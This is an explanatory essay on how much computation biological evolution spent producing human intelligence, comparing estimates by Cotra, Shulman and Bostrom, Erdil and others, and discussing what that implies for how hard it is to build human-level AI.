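# How hard is general intelligence? The argument from the computation evolution spent, and whether that cost can be skipped

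## What is the argument from evolution's computation?

The argument from evolution's computation is an attempt to judge how hard it is to build human-level artificial intelligence (AI) from how much computation biological evolution used to produce human beings. Evolution is, as far as anyone knows, the only process that has produced human-level general intelligence, so forecasters have little else to compare with. Some reason that if a process without foresight could produce it, engineers can too, and with less computation. Others suspect that engineers would need nearly as much computation as evolution used. AI counts as "human-level" here if it matches or exceeds human thinking in virtually every domain people care about, which is roughly the definition in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012).

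### A search with learning inside it

Natural selection works as a search through possible genomes, without foresight. Copying errors and sexual reproduction produce variants. Each genome is tested over the whole life of its carrier, and variants whose carriers leave more descendants become common over many generations.

In animals with brains, each of those trials includes learning, in which the brain changes its own connections in response to experience. Arithmetic in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) shows that humans must depend heavily on this learning. A human brain has around 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The genome holds about 400 megabytes, some 250,000 times less, so it cannot list the strengths of the connections. At most it can specify the brain's layout, its learning rules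 and some basic instincts. On this account, evolution searched over ways to design and train a brain, while the training itself happens during each animal's lifetime.

*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence) compares the genome to the code that engineers write to train a game-playing program, learning during a lifetime to the training run, and the adult to the trained program. In this comparison, engineers replace evolution because they write the code.

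The inner process is also much faster. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, an essay about a hypothesised sudden jump in AI capability, Quintin Pope suggests two updates per second as a cautious estimate for a brain. At that rate, a brain makes about two billion updates by age thirty, while selection acts on the genome roughly once. Culture passes some of what a person has learned to the next generation, and the rest is lost when they die.

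### The terms

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a unit of computation equal to a single arithmetic step, such as adding two numbers. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of FLOP performed each second. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train an AI model, not counting the FLOP used to run it afterwards.

Erdil estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP in its first thirty years. Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the computation of all nervous systems in evolutionary history at about 10^41 FLOP, which is at least sixteen orders of magnitude more. Forecasters call this figure the evolution anchor. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an essay on Cotra's report, explains that the lifetime figure suits an AI training run if intelligence comes mostly from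 the learning rule and little is built into a newborn brain, while the evolutionary figure suits it if most of the work was in producing the newborn brain.

Evolution's computation may have produced generality, robustness and adversarial robustness. Generality is competence across many kinds of task, including kinds not met during training. For example, a new employee can write a letter, clear a paper jam and learn an unfamiliar card game. Robustness means continuing to perform well when conditions change or rare cases occur, as when a driver who learned in summer copes with snow or a sofa in the road. Adversarial robustness means continuing to perform well when an opponent chooses the inputs to cause failure. A cashier checking banknotes needs it because a forger will use whichever fake the cashier is most likely to miss.

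### The optimistic argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early version of the argument in a 1976 paper on raw computing power and intelligence. In a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote, he wrote that the existence of several intelligent creatures should give people "great confidence" that they could soon build intelligence themselves. He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before anyone built an aeroplane.

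Moravec met resistance at once. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a computer file labeled with the initials JMC (probably John McCarthy, a founder of AI research), doubts that the ideas of the day would be enough even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. It also says that the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence if somebody programmed them well enough. Moravec's 1978 article *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* estimated that computers needed a million times more power and suggested that human equivalence might arrive by the next decade. It did not, and the example of evolution could not have warned him, because it shows that intelligence is possible but not when machines will reach it.

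The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the thought into an argument with explicit premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI of at least that level before long.
3. So, unless something prevents it, there will be such AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and the obstacles that might prevent this are disasters, lack of interest and deliberate obstruction. The argument extends from evolution to engineers because evolution works without intelligence or forethought. People have both, so in principle they should be much faster. Chalmers thought this made only a prima facie case. Someone could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to duplicate. He answered by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone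 who believes in extraordinary luck has to dispute the history itself. He also thought that software had held AI back more than hardware had, a view closer to the 1976 comments than to Moravec's.

No quantity of computation appears anywhere in this argument. To see where one might enter, it helps to follow Shulman and Bostrom, who noticed that two different arguments had been travelling under one name. They call one the argument from problem difficulty:

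1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If it is non-hard for evolutionary processes, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.
5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

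"Non-hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and that most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In the contrasting case, only one living planet in 10^1000 does. In both cases, people would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet, because nobody is around to observe the planets where it didn't. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

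Their other version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps the claims that evolution succeeded and that success was non-hard. It adds that computers will soon be fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, all the selection that went into human intelligence. Engineers would do this with genetic algorithms, programs that vary a population of candidates, score each one and breed from the best. This version depends heavily on how much computation evolution used, and Shulman and Bostrom found the amount discouraging. A straightforward re-run would stay out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power per chip. The argument would need cleverer search to make the process more efficient, perhaps by as much as thirty orders of magnitude.

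The argument from problem difficulty doesn't require repeating evolution's computation, but it does need evidence that human researchers are good at finding shortcuts, and evolution cannot provide that evidence. Shulman and Bostrom add that anyone who is optimistic enough about researchers' ingenuity doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

### The pessimistic argument

The opposing case also goes into numbered steps:

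1. Evolution spent a vast amount of computation on the way to human intelligence.
2. Much of that computation bought robustness and generality.
3. Nobody can get robustness and generality for much less than evolution paid.
4. Engineers will not command computation on that scale for a long time.
5. So human-level AI is far off.

No one seems to have published this argument whole. Its parts have defenders, though, and most of those defenders reject the conclusion.

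Writers on this question agree that evolution's computation was vast, and some think Cotra's figure is far too low. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that she counted the computation needed to simulate neurons but left out the complex environment in which the animals lived. He thinks her estimate could be too low by many orders of magnitude. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* raises the total to about 10^70 by including bodies and surroundings at the level of molecules.

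The best support for the claim that evolution's computation produced something hard to reproduce comes from Moravec. In a 1988 remark that *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* quotes, he observed that computers could reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests fairly easily, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His explanation was that evolution had worked on the older skills for longer. Erdil refines this by arguing that a skill should be hard to reproduce if it is old and if getting better at it also brought large gains in reproductive fitness. He finds that perception and movement meet both conditions, though he calls the picture speculative. It supports the pessimist's case only in part, because Erdil thinks the reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees is too new for evolution to have optimised it heavily.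 He expects machines to master mathematics and programming well before plumbing.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that no route to general intelligence takes less computation than evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a sceptic who insists that general intelligence will evolve only in a virtual world closely resembling the one our ancestors lived in, which would take enormously more computation. They think this unlikely, because a designer could build an environment that rewards abstract reasoning directly. *In the long run, only the fundamentals matter*, an unfinished essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2020, is closer to the sceptic's view. It argues that evolution did much more than maximise a score, because it kept producing new rivals and increasingly difficult problems, which intelligence needed in order to emerge. Evolution may also be computationally irreducible, meaning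 that no calculation can get to the result faster than running the process itself.

Yet the same author expects people to design AI by writing the learning program themselves, as evolution did for the brain. The pessimistic argument is weakest here, because reasons for thinking that evolution can't be simulated with little computation count against only one method of building AI. A pessimist also has to show that every other method takes a lot of computation.

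### One number, two readings

Let E be the total computation evolution used, and let N be the smallest amount with which engineers could build robust general intelligence. On the upper-limit reading, engineers will need no more than evolution used, so N ≤ E. On the lower-limit reading, they cannot build it with much less, so N ≥ E/d, where d is some modest factor, say a thousand.

Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP can be used to set both an upper limit on the computation needed and, with the thousandfold discount, a lower limit. Both limits can be true together. Google's language model PaLM, among the largest of 2022, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, which is seventeen orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure. Developers in 2022 therefore had at most seventeen orders of magnitude still to go if the upper limit is right, and at least fourteen if the lower limit is right.

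Evolution's success is direct evidence for the upper limit on the computation needed, provided that the count includes everything essential, the success was not a fluke, and engineers could run something equivalent. It is no evidence for the lower limit, because it doesn't show whether less computation would have been enough.

Correcting the total also has opposite effects on the two readings. If the total is closer to 10^70 than to 10^41, the upper limit hardly constrains a forecast, as Sempere and *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* both conclude. Someone who treats the total as a lower limit would instead have to conclude that AI is practically unattainable. The essay does not draw that conclusion, because engineers have working brains to build from.

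Settling the question would require knowing how much of evolution's computation can be skipped, and there are hardly any estimates of this. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that avoiding evolution's inefficiencies might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, for all anyone knew. A saving of 5 orders of magnitude would reduce Cotra's figure to 10^36 FLOP, far more than was used to train PaLM, while a saving of 25 would reduce it to 10^16 FLOP, which one high-end AI chip can perform in seconds or minutes.

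### Are humans general at all?

Both arguments assume that evolution produced general intelligence, which some researchers deny. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that human generality is an illusion, because people are good at what mattered for survival and cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. They consider him good at chess only by comparison with other humans, who are bad at it, because he is weak next to a computer and a program that beats him is not particularly difficult to write.

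Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They said a brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, because the brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people handle a tiny fraction of possible problems.

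*In the long run, only the fundamentals matter* offers better evidence for the other side. People have learned programming languages and developed the theory of relativity, neither of which had any counterpart in the ancestral environment. Language is between 50,000 and 2 million years old, too recent for evolution to have wired in much that is specific to it. A foal walks within an hour of birth and a human baby takes about a year, but the human later learns a far wider range of movements.

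Part of this disagreement is about what "general" means. If generality is a matter of degree, it does not require competence at every computable task, and Goldfeder and colleagues grant that humans can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Chess is also an awkward example for them, because children learn it although it played no part in human evolution. The remaining dispute is over how far this ability to adapt extends beyond the tasks that selection favoured.

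If human intelligence is a collection of survival skills, then some of evolution's computation went toward abilities that an AI for chemistry or law wouldn't need. If it is instead one general learning method, as the OpenAI recruit argues in the essay, the method may have a short description, since the genetic differences between humans and other primates are small. But something short can still take a very long search to find, as a twelve-character password does if you have to guess it. A pessimist can therefore accept this picture of the brain and still hold that finding the method took a great deal of computation.

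## How much computation did evolution perform?

Estimates of evolution's computation run from about 10^37 FLOP to 10^60. Nobody recorded the process, so each estimator picks something measurable, such as neurons, sunlight or atoms, and multiplies it by the length of evolutionary time. The estimators have also been answering two different questions, which Ahuja and Schmidt separate in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review of the objections to Cotra's figure. One is how much computation evolution used to produce human intelligence, and the other is how much people would need to repeat the process on computers. Repeating it would also require simulating an environment for the animals to live in.

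### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom first excluded the parts of evolution that engineers would not need to repeat. Computers run on electricity, so engineers needn't re-evolve the molecules that power a cell, even though much of natural selection's work may have been molecular evolution. If the insights that matter for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, the estimate can be limited to the last billion years and can exclude most organisms, since they have no nervous system. The world holds some 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single cells, but only about 10^19 insects.

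They then counted neurons rather than animals, because an evolutionary algorithm has to test every candidate, and testing usually takes most of the computation. To test a candidate brain, a program would plausibly have to run it while it develops, learns and acts, so the computation needed grows with the number of neurons.

Most of those neurons belong to insects. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that each of the 10^19 insects has 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly, which gave a total of 10^24. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. They then multiplied by ten to include all other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, and got 10^25. Humans add very little to this total, because fewer than 10^7 people were alive at once before agriculture, with under 10^18 neurons among them.

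The computation needed to simulate one neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the cell's electrical behaviour, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, and a model that divides each neuron into many compartments adds three or four orders of magnitude, up to about 10^10 FLOP/s. A model that treats groups of neurons as single units could take two or three orders of magnitude less than the very simple model, so perhaps 1 FLOP/s per neuron.

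Finally, they imagined squeezing the billion years into a one-year run, which means simulating everything 10^9 times faster than it happened:

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (1 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron) = 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s

Their published range is 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too low. To get 10^31, simulating each neuron would have to take a thousandth of a FLOP per second, or one arithmetic step every 17 minutes. They may have taken the last three orders of magnitude off 1 FLOP/s instead of 1,000, but they don't show the step. A lower bound of 10^34 also fits better with their claim that a century of Moore's law would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the day, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s. At the rate they cite, an order of magnitude every 6.7 years, a century of growth would raise that to about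 10^31, which would just about have been enough to reach their published lower bound.

All these figures are rates per second for a run lasting one year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total is between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP, or between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 if the published lower end is right. A longer run would need a proportionally lower rate, so the total would be the same.

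Shulman and Bostrom also suspected that even the low end of the estimates might be more computation than an engineer needs, because a good test of an animal's competence could take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for its natural lifespan.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra used a shorter calculation for her figure, which Sempere quotes in full. Nervous systems probably emerged around the time animals split off from other complex life, some 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds. To estimate the computation going on at any one moment, she compared very small animals with large ones. Nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms, number between 10^20 and 10^22. At an assumed 10^4 FLOP/s each, 10^21 of them perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion humans at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24, which is nearly as much.

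But there were far fewer humans for most of evolutionary history, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. So she let the nematode stand for the average animal:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra called these animals "ancestors", although nearly all of them belonged to lines that did not lead to humans. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, explains the anchor by treating evolution as one enormous search. On that view, it makes sense to count all of these animals, because the total computation of a search includes its failed attempts.

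Cotra's figure is near the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, and her neuron count and computation per neuron help explain why. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons. If that is typical, her worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, about a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's count, and her estimate allows about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Applying that rate to Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons gives about 10^43 FLOP.

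Whether nematodes dominate the total depends on how much computation insects perform. Assuming the same computation per neuron, insects perform about three times as much as nematodes if every insect has a fruit fly's brain, and about a tenth as much if a typical insect has 3,000 neurons. Either way, Cotra's shortcut is accurate to within an order of magnitude if computation per neuron is the same in every animal, but her own figures suggest it isn't. A human brain has nearly 10^11 neurons, so her 10^15 FLOP/s is about 10^4 per neuron, three hundred times her figure for worms. Human neurons have an unusually large number of connections, which may explain some of the difference. But if insect neurons performed as much computation as human ones, insects with fruit-fly brains would raise the total to around 10^44 FLOP.

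Ahuja and Schmidt found totals of this size hard to believe. They cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. On Cotra's assumptions, the world's nematodes perform that much computation in two seconds, yet GPT-4 can plainly do more than they accomplish in that time. This is a reason to doubt that engineers need anything like as much computation as evolution used, and Cotra gave the evolution anchor only a tenth of the weight in her forecast. But the comparison gives no reason to think her estimate of the nematodes' computation is wrong.

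### Counting sunlight

Erdil asked how much computation the energy used by living things could have powered, rather than counting animals. Nearly all of that energy comes from the sun.

Physics sets a minimum price. Suppose a memory cell may hold either 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell now has one possible state where it had two. By the second law of thermodynamics the lost disorder has to turn up somewhere else, normally as heat in the surroundings, and producing that heat takes energy. The least energy that can do the job is the Landauer limit:

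E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. *Bits per Joule*, an essay on the thermodynamics of intelligence, calculates that one joule can therefore erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits. The limit does not apply to computations that erase nothing. Wolpert (2018), in *The free energy requirements of biological organisms; implications for evolution*, extended the reasoning from erasing bits to arbitrary computations, including the noisy ones that organisms perform, and used the flow of sunlight to set an upper bound on how fast the whole biosphere can process information. Erdil's estimate is a rougher version of the same idea.

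Ahuja and Schmidt set out his steps:

1. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, which is roughly the sunlight it absorbs.
2. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of outer space, that would pay for 10^47 bit erasures a year.
3. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which removes two orders of magnitude.
4. Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three.
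5. Real physical systems use much more energy than the limit, which removes four or five.
6. Most of the energy did nothing for evolution, which removes two or three.

The deductions total ten to thirteen orders of magnitude and leave 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settled on 10^36, which comes to 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Physicists know the amount of sunlight and the Landauer limit well, but the last three deductions are guesses that together can change the answer by a factor of a thousand.

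Ahuja and Schmidt tried to do better by using humans as the yardstick. Most sunlight isn't used to process information, so an average joule of it should yield less computation than a joule used by a human. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, therefore divides the available energy by the energy a human uses per FLOP. One version counts all the energy in a person's food and gives an upper bound of 2 × 10^40 FLOP. The other counts only the energy the brain uses and gives 6 × 10^40. Ahuja and Schmidt offer the smaller number as a tighter upper bound than Cotra's 10^41. Their best guesses are lower, at about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

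Ahuja and Schmidt's results don't follow from the method they describe. A billion years of sunlight at 4 × 10^24 joules a year comes to 4 × 10^33 joules. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule, and a whole body running on 100 watts gets 10^13. The total is then 2 × 10^47 FLOP at the brain's efficiency and 4 × 10^46 at the body's, two or three million times more than they report. A discount for the share of sunlight that reaches nerve cells could explain the difference, since plants capture only a little of the light, animals eat only some of the plants, and neurons use a fraction of what the animals eat. But Ahuja and Schmidt don't explain the gap, and such a discount would make the result depend again on a guess about animals, which the method was supposed to avoid.

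It is safer to treat sunlight as setting an upper limit of roughly 10^47 FLOP on the computation nervous systems can have done. Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP is well below that limit. At the efficiency of a human brain, it would take 2 × 10^27 joules, less than a millionth of the sunlight's energy.

The ceiling applies only if brains are the right thing to count. The Santa Fe Institute treats the chemical networks in all organisms as performing computation. By that measure, the biosphere does orders of magnitude more computation per joule of sunlight than current supercomputers do per joule.

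### Bodies and surroundings

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* gives the fullest argument for counting more than neural activity. Neural activity improves a brain during a lifetime, but selection acts on whether the whole animal survives and breeds. A neuron firing matters to selection only through its effect on survival, and the same is true of a heartbeat, a digestive enzyme or a change in the weather. On this view, there is no good reason to count neural activity and leave out the rest.

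To reach its total of 10^70, the essay allows 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a further factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, one FLOP per atom per second, and 10^16 seconds. But those inputs multiply to 10^60:

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 × 10^16 = 10^60 FLOP

Ahuja and Schmidt attribute the 10^70 to a typing error. The mistake goes beyond a typo, because the essay also gives its total as 10^30 times Cotra's, when the real ratio is 10^19. The conclusion still holds, since nobody could perform 10^60 FLOP either.

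Even the corrected estimate is uncertain. Ahuja and Schmidt call the factor of 10^6 arbitrary and doubt that every atom in every human mattered to the evolution of intelligence. They also think one FLOP per atom per second is far too little, because each atom's behaviour depends on the atoms around it. Simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so a realistic estimate could be fifteen or more orders of magnitude higher. The total depends almost entirely on the level of detail simulated, and the essay acknowledges that the right level could be the cell or even the quantum state.

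Meeting Sempere's objection about the missing environment would take less computation. He compares the environment to the board in a game of Go, which a program learning the game has to simulate along with the player. He doesn't claim to know how detailed the simulated world must be. His examples range from the computer game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to a model of the whole Earth as precise as meteorologists' models of the atmosphere.

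Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation the hardware for these two examples would perform in a billion years. Minecraft came to 5 × 10^27 FLOP and a global atmospheric model to 4 × 10^29, both negligible next to 10^41. These figures are only weakly reassuring, because a single game of Minecraft is too small for 10^21 worms and an atmospheric model contains no food for them. Ahuja and Schmidt then spent about fifteen hours looking for the coarsest world that might still produce intelligence, but gave up, partly because the answer would be a guess about what evolution could have done without, not a description of what it did.

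Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied to Sempere in the comments that Cotra's 10^25 FLOP for each simulated second of neural activity would round to the same figure if another 4 × 10^24 were added for the surroundings. Spread over the Earth's 5 × 10^14 square metres of surface, the addition comes to about 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre. A square ten metres across would get 10^12 FLOP/s, about what a high-end graphics card delivers. He thought that was probably enough for a very detailed simulation of the physics.

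The budget is tight once nematodes are counted. With 10^21 of them on the planet, each of those squares holds about 200 million, so each worm's share of the graphics card is about 4,000 FLOP/s, less than half of what Cotra allows for its neurons. That might be enough for a worm, whose senses are mostly chemical, thermal and tactile, because a few thousand arithmetic steps a second can update a handful of nearby concentrations and pressures. But it leaves little for the worm's own body or the bacteria it eats. Dividing the budget by surface area also makes it look more generous than it is, because much of animal evolution took place in the sea. The ocean is nearly four kilometres deep on average, so the budget there is only two or three million FLOP/s per cubic metre. Creatures and currents would also cross from one square to the next, adding computation at every boundary.

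Kokotajlo recognized the problem with the worms and estimated that giving each one a graphics card's worth of computation, 10^11 FLOP/s, would add about seven orders of magnitude and bring the total to around 10^48 FLOP. But he didn't think the worms mattered that much. If only creatures of roughly human size need a detailed world, and there are ten billion of them, the original allowance gives each about 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic graphics.

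So a world about as detailed as a good computer game fits within Cotra's total, at least for large animals. Nobody has shown that intelligence would evolve in one. Cotra assumed that simulating the animals would take more computation than simulating their surroundings, partly because programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games do, and programs that played better would use more. But programmers designed those games to run on little computation. Shulman and Bostrom suggest an artificial world designed to reward reasoning, whose surroundings would take even less computation, but nobody knows how to design one.

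### The space of possible brains

In *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, Jennifer Lin (2022) agreed that simulating the environment might take a significant share of the computation, but she didn't expect it to be a bottleneck, given the state of virtual reality. She was more worried that to re-run evolution, a programmer has to specify which designs the search may try, and no amount of FLOP would supply that specification.

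Evolution searched among the brains that DNA can build. Lin thought this space was much larger than the space of AI designs researchers had in 2020, in ways nobody knows how to specify. In brains, signals run both forward and backward, the wiring changes during life, and the rules by which their state changes from moment to moment seem more complicated than those of artificial networks. A programmer who spends 10^41 FLOP on a similar search may still fail, because the space she defines could be too narrow to contain anything intelligent or too broad for the search to find it.

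Lin suggested measuring the search space and then estimating how much computation a search would take, with an exhaustive search as the upper bound. That bound would be too high to be useful. Shulman and Bostrom mention a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. DNA has four letters, so a stretch only 67 letters long has more than 10^40 possible versions. Evolution can't have tried every version of even that short stretch, let alone of a whole genome. It succeeded because small changes to a working animal often produce another working animal, and a programmer's search space would need the same property.

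Computer programs mostly lack it. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, describes a system that took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that prints "hi" and 6,057,200 to evolve one that prints "I love all humans". He found no case of anyone evolving from scratch, without human help, a program that would take an experienced programmer an hour to write. He attributes this to the amount of computation required. Other researchers he quotes say that computer code, unlike genetic code, breaks too easily under mutation. If they are right, more computation wouldn't have helped much, and Lin's objection is a serious one for anybody who plans to evolve AI as ordinary code. It has less force against evolving neural networks, because small changes to their connections usually change their behaviour only a little.

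How much this should worry a forecaster depends mostly on intuition. One reader who disagreed with Lin guessed that she saw about a 50 percent chance that the brain has some special design current methods can't reach. He thought Cotra put the chance at 10 percent, and he considered even 5 percent generous.

### What each estimate counts

The table gives totals in FLOP. None of them includes a correction for the possibility that evolution on Earth was lucky.

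| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, as published | All animals' neurons, over a billion years | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |
| The same, recalculated from their inputs | The same | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Cotra | All nervous systems, with nematodes as the average animal | 10^41 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, energy from food | Sunlight, at the efficiency of a human body | At most 2 × 10^40; best guess 2 × 10^37 |
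| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain energy | Sunlight, at the efficiency of a human brain | At most 6 × 10^40; best guess 9 × 10^37 |
| The last two, recalculated without a discount | The same | At most 4 × 10^46 and 2 × 10^47 |
| Erdil | Sunlight, at the Landauer limit with deductions | 10^45 |
| Kokotajlo's costly case | Nervous systems, plus a graphics card for every worm | 10^48 |
| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, corrected from 10^70 | Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 |

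Uncertainty about the animals explains little of this spread. The number of nematodes is uncertain by a factor of a hundred, the number of neurons in a typical insect by a factor of perhaps thirty, and the age of nervous systems by a factor of less than two. Better fieldwork could change the estimated total by two or three orders of magnitude.

Uncertainty about how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron accounts for ten orders of magnitude in Shulman and Bostrom's range. This is partly a factual question, because neuroscientists could in principle find out which details of a neuron affect what an animal learns and does, and which a simulation can ignore. But they are far from agreeing. Ahuja and Schmidt note that estimates for the human brain alone run from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

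The remaining differences come from choosing what to count, and more data about the past won't remove them. Compared with simulating only nervous systems, simulating a detailed world for every worm adds seven orders of magnitude, and simulating every atom adds nineteen. Using 10^41 as an upper limit assumes that intelligence could have evolved in a world that takes little computation to simulate. It is much harder to believe that hardly any of the molecular detail could have been left out, as someone who uses 10^60 as a lower limit must assume.

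## What did evolution get for its computation?

Most of the computation in these estimates went into animals finding food, avoiding enemies and remembering the way home. It contributed to the design of the human brain only where it affected which genes reached the next generation. The pessimistic argument works only if a large part of the total produced robustness and generality that engineers also need. If most of it was waste, the total is a poor guide to how much computation engineers will need.

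### Selection for other things

Natural selection favours traits that leave more descendants, and Shulman and Bostrom list reasons why greater intelligence often doesn't. Improvements to intelligence can use more energy or delay maturity, so a cleverer animal may have fewer offspring. Where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from what they learn. Much selection also acts on traits unrelated to thinking, such as immune systems, which must keep changing because parasites do, though such arms races may have made animals more robust.

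Selection also searches inefficiently. A population can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a better design exists further off. The same lethal mutations occur generation after generation. And selection doesn't exploit similarities between the effects of different mutations, as a programmer could. Shulman and Bostrom thought an engineer could avoid all of these problems fairly easily, for example by setting a smooth series of harder and harder intelligence tests. But they found no basis for calculating how much computation this would save, so their guesses range from 5 to 25 orders of magnitude.

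Some of these savings must be small. An embryo that dies of a lethal mutation before it has much of a nervous system adds almost nothing to a count of neural computation. Avoiding selection for other traits would probably save more, but even if only a thousandth of all selection had anything to do with intelligence, directing all of it at intelligence would save about three orders of magnitude. Most of a saving of 25 orders of magnitude would have to come from somewhere else. The obvious candidate is shortening the test of each brain, which takes a whole lifetime under natural selection.

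### What a lifetime leaves behind

A human brain makes more than a billion updates in the time it takes selection to adjust the genes once. What the brain learns from those updates is lost at death, because experience changes the brain but not the DNA in eggs or sperm. The genes of the next generation depend only on how many offspring each individual had and how many survived.

Culture prevents part of this loss. If people pass on just one ten-thousandth of what they learn, that is still more than 100,000 updates per generation, compared with one from selection. But culture on this scale is very recent, so for nearly all of the time the estimates cover, almost everything a brain learned was lost when the animal died.

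Evolution used computation wastefully. At most 10^7 people were alive at once before agriculture. If each performed 10^24 FLOP (the middle of Erdil's range) over thirty years, one generation used up to 10^31 FLOP for a single round of selection.

### How much can one generation add?

Researchers have tried since at least 1961 to measure how much information a round of selection can add to a species. The unit is the bit, which is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) describes the geneticist Motoo Kimura's method. If a type of organism grows from a share p of the population to all of it, selection has created log2(1/p) bits. A type that starts as one animal in 1,024 therefore yields 10 bits.

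This sets a speed limit. Suppose the population doubles each generation and half of the offspring die before breeding. At best, the favoured type doubles its share each time, so it needs ten generations to go from one in 1,024 to everybody. That is 10 bits in ten generations, or one per generation. Stronger selection would finish sooner, but it wouldn't change the number of deaths needed to spread a gene variant. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) credits this result to J. B. S. Haldane and explains that Kimura noticed the number of deaths is the same quantity as the information gained.

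Even Kimura's measure may be too generous. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* argues that if a population contains only two types, learning which one won answers a single yes-or-no question, so it can't provide more than one bit, however rare the winner was at first.

The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sex raises the limit enormously. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, sets out MacKay's model in order to attack it. Each animal has a genome of G bits, every bit is either good or bad, and fitness is simply the number of good bits. The population doubles each generation and only the fitter half breeds. Without sex, the gain is at most about one bit per generation, because a good mutation in one animal can't be combined with a good mutation in another, and their descendants have to compete. With sex, it works like this:

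1. Start with random bits. The average animal has G/2 good ones, and by the mathematics of coin-tossing the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is √G/2.
2. Remove the less fit half. The average among the survivors is higher than before by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G bits.
3. Let the survivors mate. Each child gets a random mixture of its parents' bits, which restores most of the spread, so selection can do the same again.

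The gain is therefore on the order of √G bits per generation for a genome of G bits. For a genome of 10^8 bits, it is about 4,000 bits per generation at first, and it shrinks as the bad bits run out.

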